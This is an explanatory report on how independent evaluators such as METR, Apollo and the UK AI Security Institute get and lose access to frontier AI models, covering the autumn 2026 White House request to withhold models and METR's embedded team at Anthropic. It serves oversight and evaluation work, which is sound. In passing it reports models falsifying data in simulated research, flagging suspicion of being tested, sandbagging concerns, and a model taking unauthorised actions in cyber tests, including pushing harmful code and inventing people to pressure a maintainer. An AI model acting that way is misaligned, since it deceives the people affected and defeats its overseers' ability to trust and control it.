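# Keeping independent evaluators' access to frontier AI models when companies or governments change course

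## How outside evaluators get access, and how they can lose it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer, the company that trains it, usually keeps the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on its own servers, and everyone else uses the model by sending it queries. Before a release, developers test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and for unsafe behaviour, such as deceiving users. They report the results in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model.

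Developers do most of this testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards and found that 68% were internal. The rest come from a small set of independent evaluators, which are private or governmental bodies outside the developer that test its models or safety practices. The same few evaluators appear across developers, and developers help fund some of them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that evaluators usually see non-public information under one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely learn. Whoever grants this access can generally withdraw it. Access would be durable if neither the developer nor a state could withdraw it at will, quickly and without consequences.

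### Who does the testing, and what they need

Six organisations matter most here. METR, an American non-profit, measures how much work a model can do on its own, and especially whether it could take over AI research. Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage. SecureBio tests for biological knowledge that could help somebody make a weapon, and Transluce builds tools for examining what goes on inside a model. The other two are government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it has been building its testing team since November 2023.

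The access evaluators need depends on what they are testing. Biology testers need a "helpful-only" version of a model, one without the training that makes it refuse, because a refusal to answer a question about viruses doesn't show what the model knows. Apollo needs the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, because deception is hard to tell from a mistake without it. Evaluators testing safeguards must be able to switch the safety filters on and off. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, along with design details and known weaknesses, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Studying a model's internals requires its activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing a text. Training records help evaluators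 guess which dangerous abilities a model may have picked up.

Interviews with company staff matter too. METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reproduces, drew mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. METR also ran three tests of its own. It concluded that the model probably could not reliably carry out a frontier research project of several weeks by itself. This judgement is useful, but most of the evidence for it came from Anthropic, and METR could not disclose one of its sources.

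### How deep the access goes

Charnock and colleagues sort access to the model itself into three levels by depth. With black-box access, the evaluator can send queries and read outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigned to each word, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data. With white-box access, the evaluator can see everything inside the model, including activations and gradients (the signals that steer training), and can fine-tune it towards any goal.

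From these they build three access levels, each of which also covers information and time. Suppose a model does badly on a virology test.

- At Access Level 1 the evaluator has black-box access, the system prompt and a list of the safety measures. It can report that the model failed with the prompts it tried, and often whether the model refused or did not know. It cannot exclude that cleverer prompting would bring the knowledge out.
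- Access Level 2 brings grey-box access and a detailed description of the developer's own tests. The evaluator can fine-tune the model on virology and test it again. If the score stays low, the claim that the model lacks the ability is much firmer, though a hidden behaviour may still go unnoticed.
- Access Level 3 means white-box access and full internal reports. Now the evaluator can search the activations for signs of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Even this gives evidence and no guarantee.

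Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer the middle level of access today. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model.

Access levels describe what the evaluator receives. Brundage and many coauthors, including staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, instead grade how far the public may trust the evaluator's conclusion. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AAL) range from a short test to arms-control verification, and they give very uncertain cost estimates for these levels.

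| Assurance level | Time and rough cost | A conclusion the auditor could reach | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Three weeks of remote testing turned up no sign that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out; anything the company conceals |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The company's own capability tests hold up when repeated, and staff followed the release procedure | Secret training runs; long-running concealment |
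| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Records of computing use show no hidden training run above an agreed size | Sophisticated tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning, even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They judged that the upper two levels were not yet achievable, and that 2027 was the earliest plausible date for either. Revocable access is a bigger problem at the higher levels. An evaluator who finishes a three-week test can keep the result if access ends, although it soon becomes outdated. But a finding that there are no hidden training runs holds only while monitoring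 continues, so a developer that can switch off the monitoring can also invalidate the finding.

Developers describe a more modest role for outside evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, says outside assessments can confirm or supplement internal ones "where appropriate", which leaves the company to decide when they are appropriate.

### How long the testing lasts

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most serious risks and test methods. Charnock and colleagues include that figure in even their lowest access level. Most published testing periods have been much shorter.

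| Model and release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI, Apollo | Less than a week |
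| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; one week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days |

The last two rows come from Anthropic's system card and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The others come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, for which the blogger miclchen used an AI model to find quotations in system cards and evaluators' reports, then spot-checked the results. Charnock and colleagues give the same figure for Sonnet 4.5. Many system cards disclose no duration, so the list may not be typical. It also mixes evaluators who do different kinds of work, so it is weak evidence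 of any trend. GPT-5 came closest to the European norm. METR received a first version on 10 July 2025, four weeks before release, and worked on it for three of those weeks. OpenAI's earlier red-teamers, outsiders who attack a model to find its faults, seem to have had versions of GPT-4o for longer, about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024.

Having only a few days with a model limited what Apollo could conclude. It declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments would have taken too long to develop. It had three days with GPT-6 Astra, two of them with a visible chain of thought. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, in 41% of samples at one of the higher reasoning settings, Astra said it suspected it was being tested, and a model that behaves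 well when it suspects a test may behave differently in use. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short window, the low rates are not substantial evidence either way.

### How access ends, and why it sometimes should

Withdrawal is any step by a developer or a state that ends, narrows, delays or degrades an evaluator's access. The simplest form is ending access outright. A developer can have good reason to do this, such as being unable to contain a test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations in 2026 after an incident to which weak security controls and the model's own behaviour both contributed.

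A developer can also let an agreement expire. It may do so for practical reasons, since supervising outsiders takes staff and another evaluator may suit the next model better. But expiry is also the quietest way to drop a critic, because the developer doesn't have to give a reason. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

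When access is narrowed, evaluators can still test a model but see less of it. Apollo, for instance, had no chain-of-thought access to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of testing with that of the older GPT-5.5. The arguments for limiting access are mostly about security. An outsider can work out a model's size and parts of its design from its word probabilities, and a malicious tester could use an unfiltered version to help with a cyberattack. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (RUSI, 2026) pairs types of access with risks such as theft of intellectual property and manipulation of the model. RUSI, a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts for it, including some from the developers. Charnock and colleagues accept these dangers but argue that safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts, monitored rooms and activity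 logs, can contain most of them.

Developers usually shorten the test because of the release date. Each extra week takes up staff time and may lose the developer its lead over rivals. There is also a technical argument for a shorter test, since a model may change so much in 20 business days that the version being tested no longer resembles the one on sale.

A related problem is silent alteration, where the developer changes the model or its filters without telling the evaluator. Changes are often welcome, since a developer ought to fix the flaws it learns of, but there may be nobody outside the company who sees the repaired version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that after testing exposed a problem in GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but AISI could not check the final configuration. Nothing suggests that OpenAI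 hid the change, but an evaluator in AISI's position still cannot vouch for the product that people use.

A developer can also block an evaluator's report or delete passages from it, which can be justified, since a full transcript may contain details of a pathogen or a working method for defeating a filter. It can veto individual members of the evaluator's staff. Someone who visits several developers may carry know-how between them without meaning to, and screening visitors is routine in other sensitive industries. Both powers especially affect embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer on its equipment, as METR's have at Anthropic. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than a hundred people, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and to be open about the nature of their access.

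Finally, a government can order or pressure a developer to withhold a model from an evaluator, particularly a foreign one. If the model can find unknown security flaws, the government may reasonably treat it as sensitive and want to fix its own systems before others get access to it. A contract between the developer and the evaluator offers little protection, because the government is not a party to it.

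In all these cases, a company or government can take the same action for a good reason or a bad one. To outsiders, pausing an evaluator's access for security looks much like punishing the evaluator for an unwelcome report, at least until someone has to give the reason.

### Do developers act on what evaluators find?

Lasting access is worth less if developers ignore what outside evaluators find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the broadest study so far of whether they do. Stephen Casper, a co-author of both the access and the auditing papers, and three colleagues collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible hazard, judged by the developers' own safety frameworks.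 Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and credited to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211, and only one case led to binding action.

The 86% figure probably overstates inaction, because a developer that quietly repairs a flaw, or announces a repair without naming the evaluator, counts as not having responded. Outsiders can't tell how large the overstatement is. An evaluator has to be let back in to test whether a flaw is gone, and access by permission is weakest after the evaluator has delivered bad news.

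### Four questions about any arrangement

How durable an evaluator's access is depends on who can end it, for what reasons and how fast, and on what the evaluator keeps afterwards.

More than one party can often end an evaluator's access, since a developer's promise does not bind a government. An agreement that allows termination only for a security breach protects a critic better than one that allows it for any reason or none, provided that someone other than the developer can judge whether a breach took place. Disputes need to be settled quickly because testing windows are so short. An evaluator that has three days and loses two of them to a dispute has lost most of its testing time, even if the dispute is decided in its favor. If its wider access ends, the evaluator might keep its data and transcripts, the right to publish, or continued use of the model version it has already tested, which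 others need to repeat the work. At a minimum, it could keep the right to say publicly what it was refused, what the developer redacted, and how these limits affect its findings.

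## The White House request to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute

For about six weeks in the autumn of 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) could not count on seeing new American models before their release. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had set it up in November 2023, and the leading developers had let it test their models early ever since. They did so voluntarily, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), so AISI could not make them continue.

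This voluntary access was extensive. In September 2025 Anthropic said that government researchers received its models at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. eWeek reports that the testers tried to get past early versions of the safeguards and that Anthropic changed its defences based on their findings. Testing after launch can still find flaws, but people are already using the model by then.

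### Anthropic releases a model without AISI

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without submitting it to AISI. This was the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to admit more partners, including foreign ones. American bodies similar to AISI did receive the model, according to a Financial Times story summarised in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).

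The British government responded mildly in public. The Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it did not have the model. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision privately worried officials in Whitehall and at AISI.

One possible reason for the decision is an accident at AISI in July. AISI was testing models' cyber abilities with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. eWeek reports that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, and that 17 of those actions involved Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model offered harmful code to a real open-source project and invented people to urge its maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic paused some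 outside cyber evaluations after the accident. AISI (2026) describes extensive work since then on the security and monitoring of its tests.

The accident could justify pausing cyber testing until AISI had fixed the problem. It is a weaker reason to withhold new models from AISI altogether, because AISI also studies whether models behave as their makers intend, and much of that work doesn't need a live internet connection.

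Pressure from Washington is the other possible reason, but it doesn't fully explain the decision either. Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected US organisations after a government review, and AISI could still test it, so something seems to have changed between the two releases.

### The request and its reversal

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Politico also reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far, citing Mythos 5.1.

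The date of the request is uncertain. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, places it in September and says it prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic launched that model on September 1, so either the request came before September or Anthropic anticipated it.

A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons for the request. The White House wanted American systems to be secure before partners received the models. It also wanted to go first "because they're American companies", which the official said had been the policy for every new frontier model. The length of the delay depends on the reason. A test takes days or weeks and securing the country's computer systems could take months, but the companies' nationality gives no point at which the delay would end.

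It is also unclear how consistently the White House had applied the policy. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week it launched in early September, which fits the official's account only if American testers had already finished with it. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the request covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies launched all three on 22 September, the day Donald Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations.

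On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that developers could now give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to Reuters. Butcher, also drawing on the Telegraph, credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and says the change restored access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind as well as the other two companies.

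The reversal allowed the companies to share their models with AISI but did not require them to. At least one company, Anthropic, did. The contents list in its system card for Mythos 5.1 has no section on AISI. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a section-by-section review published on 11 November, indicates that the card for the model's successor has one on "UK AISI Testing". AISI's access to Anthropic's models had therefore resumed by then, though the heading doesn't show how long AISI had for testing or which safeguards it could switch off. The evidence for OpenAI and Google DeepMind is weaker because it rests on the Telegraph's report.

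### What AISI could test in the meantime

AISI kept working on models it already had. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, published on 23 October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The team found similar results in other developers' models, so AISI must have been able to run several companies' models for at least part of the time between July and October.

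The institute could also have used any publicly available model. Claude Fable 5.1, which went on general sale on 1 September, has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 but stricter safeguards. It is a poor substitute for cyber testing because when its filters detect a risky request, they pass the work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. As a result, Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card. A British tester running cyber tests with an ordinary account would mostly have been measuring Opus 4.8.

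Other outsiders tested the new release. METR assessed its research abilities, and the company Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours trying to defeat Fable 5.1's safeguards. But AISI did not have the new model, so it could not check whether Anthropic had corrected the behaviour behind the July accident. Anthropic reported severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5, and cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. AISI was an obvious choice to repeat that comparison because it had reported the original problem.

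### What bound the companies

A request from a White House office has no legal force. Its nearest legal basis was an executive order, an instruction from the president to federal agencies, which Trump had signed in early June. The order set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government their models 30 days before a broader release. It also ruled out turning this into a licensing regime, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. The government was to see the models before any other "trusted partner", and a classified threshold would determine which models were covered, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. By the summer, it was therefore official policy for the American government to review models before anyone else, if companies agreed to take part.

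An export rule would have bound the companies, and the US government had already used one. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Claude Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. The Commerce Department was concerned that users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for every customer because it saw no easy way to comply otherwise. The government later lifted the restrictions.

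As written, the June directive would also have barred AISI's British staff, but it named only those two models. Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing with AISI in September, but he cites no new directive. Stan and Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) describe a request.

Contracts also don't seem to have required the companies to share new models with AISI or to withhold them. The companies gave AISI access voluntarily, so it had no promise to hold them to. The American government's testing agreements are memoranda of understanding, which usually record what the parties intend to do and are hard to enforce in court.

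The companies were therefore probably free to refuse, but refusing could have harmed them. In late June the same White House office, together with the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". He wrote this less than two weeks after the directive that led Anthropic to cut off all its customers.

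By July, the US government appeared to be choosing who could join Anthropic's and OpenAI's early-access programmes. CNBC reported that companies and other organisations now needed government approval, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The White House disagreed with CNBC's sources and called participation voluntary. A US official said in a statement carried by Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic's Most Powerful* that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

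Anthropic had a further reason for caution, because the Pentagon had declared it a "supply chain risk" in the spring and effectively blacklisted it, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes. RUSI argues that a company in this position has little leverage to refuse a voluntary request. Agreeing can also bring rewards, because a company on good terms with the security agencies can win government contracts. RUSI thinks a shared industry standard for access would make such pressure easier to resist, since each company now negotiates alone. That seems right for voluntary requests, but a standard would not help against a directive like the one in June.

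These limits also affected another ally, the European Union. Its cybersecurity agency received Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic had promised it, and still had no access to Mythos 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

### Is a government tester secure?

The American tester, CAISI, was in a much better position than AISI in September because its own government wanted it to go first. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the parties have since renegotiated them. The Trump administration remade an earlier institute into CAISI, with a mandate centred on national security. American government testing has thus continued through a change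 of president, but the institute's name, its priorities and the terms of its testing have changed.

The rules are hard to see from outside. On 4 August, officials met technology companies to finalise a security review for advanced models before release. The review covers only closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. At the time it was unclear when or whether the White House would publish the details, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). Outsiders relied largely on unnamed people for information, such as the four cited in giga.law's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. If the rules set a deadline for giving allied testers a model, outsiders have no way to hold anyone to it.

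AISI has also survived changes of government, during which its name changed from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers could shrink or reorganise it without asking Parliament to repeal a law. Bloomberg calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, but it still lost access to Mythos 5.1. Besides money for staff and computers, AISI needs the developers' consent and, since September, the US government's tolerance.

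However, because AISI is part of the British government, Narayan could take its case to Washington in a way that a small non-profit could not. This helped to restore access quickly, but it also makes access depend partly on wider diplomatic relations between Britain and America. Britain wants common international safety standards, while Trump has favoured self-regulation, including the White House Accord that AI companies recently signed. A dispute over regulation, or over something unrelated to AI, could put AISI's testing at risk again.

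### Attacks on private evaluators

Private evaluators could be a fallback when governments fall out, but they have political problems too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing groups are too close to the leading companies. Critics have also singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned with the dangers of AI.

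Some of the complaints concern METR's ties to AI developers. METR investigated a security incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, and one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well placed to judge its models.

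The replies answer only part of the criticism. Refusing the companies' money removes one conflict of interest, and the order of events makes it less likely that the board seat influenced the investigation. But family ties and moves between jobs can affect judgement without payment, which is why other professions require people to disclose such ties or step aside. The complaint about effective altruism is weaker because, although evaluators who worry about AI may be inclined to find danger, readers can look for that bias in their published methods and results.

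The alternatives have conflicts too. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, but they are fierce competitors. Large contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients, and a contractor may hesitate to offend a government or company it hopes to work for. Attacks on evaluators' ties matter for lasting access because a developer or official who wants to drop a critical evaluator can cite those ties and say the decision is about independence.

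### Should American testers go first?

There are real security reasons for an American review. OpenAI classifies Astra's cyber capability as "critical", so the United States had reason to repair its own systems first. Each additional organisation that holds an unfiltered model also increases the risk that someone will steal or misuse it. AISI's accident in July showed that even a skilled government tester can lose control of an experiment.

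Keeping AISI out does little to reduce these risks, though. Anthropic had already given Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations, and AISI is an allied government's specialist body. The models may be less secure at the companies than at AISI. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that the companies' security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If the July accident was the concern, the government or the developer could have asked AISI to improve its containment and restored access once it had.

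The loss of a second tester is harder to measure, but the July case gives some idea of it. A test by AISI exposed behaviour in Mythos 5 that Anthropic then had to investigate. In its next system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about incidents in cyber evaluations. American testers might have found the same behaviour, but two teams with different methods are less likely to miss the same problem. AISI also publishes some of its work, whereas the American review uses a classified threshold.

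Britain could still test a model after an American review if that review started early enough. Some recent outside testing has lasted only a few days. If CAISI used all of the 30 days before a release and AISI had to wait, AISI would get the model on launch day. A fixed handover date, say ten days into the period, would let American agencies start their repairs first and still leave AISI nearly three weeks. As reported, the request was for AISI to wait until the Americans finished, so any American delay would reduce AISI's testing time.

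### Who could end AISI's access, and what it kept

Either the developer or the US government could end AISI's access, and the British government could not prevent it. Either could cite grounds as broad as national security or as simple as a company's nationality, and no independent body had to agree that those grounds applied. States have expelled international inspectors for reasons that only the states themselves judged, and AISI had even less protection than most inspectors because no treaty or statute entitled it to access.

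AISI's access could end very quickly. Anthropic had only to leave it out of one release, and in June a single letter had cut off every foreign user of two models. Restoring AISI's access took about 40 days, counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 to the Telegraph's report. That is fast for diplomacy, but in that time Anthropic and OpenAI released at least four models that AISI had reportedly not been cleared to see in advance.

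AISI kept its records of earlier tests, its ability to study some older models and its freedom to publish, which it used in October for the Mythos 5 investigation. It could also say publicly that it lacked Mythos 5.1. It did not keep a copy of any new model, and it received no promise about the next one. The legislation Narayan was reportedly planning that month concerned how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches. Even a British law requiring access might fail if Washington issued another export directive, since the companies and their weights are largely in the United States. This is one reason for technical proposals to spread the keys to a model across several countries.

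## METR inside Anthropic

While AISI waited for new American models, METR staff were working inside Anthropic. They had employee-level access, meaning about as much access to internal systems, models and staff as the developer's own risk team. No government acted as an intermediary, so the arrangement shows how far a company's own promise can protect an evaluator.

### From a pledge to an agreement

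METR had been reviewing Anthropic's safety claims for about a year, mostly by reading documents. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low risk of sabotage, and METR assessed that argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to *Updates*, METR's list of publications.

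METR also criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of a model automating AI research. METR then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR evidently kept its access despite the criticism, since by August its staff were at Anthropic for a much deeper assessment.

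In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly committed the company to this kind of work in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He was worried that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and he called on the industry to slow down. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) reproduces the passage on evaluators, in which Amodei asks every frontier company to give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei called this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, compared it to the supervisors who work inside some banks, and said that Anthropic would do it without waiting for anyone else.

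Verification matters more for a promise to slow down than for an ordinary model release. Rivals can buy access to a released model and test it, but they cannot see how fast another company is training the next one. Each company would have to trust what the others said, or trust somebody who had been inside those companies.

Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at about the same time. According to Anthropic's summary, signatories pledged "to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". As worded there, the pledge gives METR very little protection. Anthropic could replace METR with a friendlier evaluator and still keep the pledge, which sets no minimum for how much evaluators can see or how long they stay. Because the Accord is a form of self-regulation, the most likely penalty for breaking it is political, and would depend on how much the White House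 at the time cared about outside evaluation.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see this material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. Anthropic said it was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

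### The terms

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). They have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 2026). For the earlier reviews, METR had relied largely on what Anthropic sent it. Direct access gives evaluators a better chance of finding documents that staff didn't think to mention or didn't want to mention.

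Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's findings, which is a change from METR's earlier terms. Under those terms, Anthropic could have blocked a review that METR published on 20 October, or deleted any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions, and that they made minor changes after its feedback but changed none of their conclusions during its review. They expect different terms to govern future work. An evaluator who knows that the company can block a report may write a milder one, even if the company never uses that power.

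Anthropic kept the right to redact information from an evaluator's report before publication, but published descriptions differ on how broad that right is. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can require redactions of "certain sensitive findings", which suggests a narrow right. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major product of the team's work, states that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information". Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so this right covers nearly all the evidence that makes such access worth having. The descriptions may differ because the assessment began two months before Anthropic announced its terms.

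Under the approach to transparency it published on 14 October, METR has a counterbalancing right to disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether any finding depends significantly on the missing information. Without this right, an evaluator might have to publish a report without saying that anything had been removed, and readers would assume they were seeing all the evidence.

In his passage on evaluators, Amodei asks for "ongoing" access but specifies no minimum term, notice period or grounds on which a company may end the arrangement. METR's statements about redaction cover what it may publish, not when it must leave.

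### The first assessment

METR published its assessment on 5 November. It set out to measure how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the change was due to AI doing the research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment but accepted free tokens (the units in which developers sell the use of their models) and spent most of them on data analysis.

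METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

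The estimate depends heavily on judgement. In one of the alternatives, METR included models from all developers, and the estimate fell to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

The cause of the acceleration is even harder to establish. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%, but stressed that it was uncertain. Other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. An outsider probably could not have made even a rough estimate of AI's share, because it depends on how the company's researchers use AI and on what else changed over the same period.

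### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Readers can still see the main estimate, its interval, how far it moves under other assumptions, and which conclusions rest on redacted evidence. They could also attempt a cruder version of the benchmark comparison with public scores for released models. But they cannot repeat METR's weighing of the rest of the evidence. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to put it together. Redaction does the most damage when evidence is this ambiguous,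 because readers must trust METR's judgement about what the evidence means as well as its honesty in reporting it.

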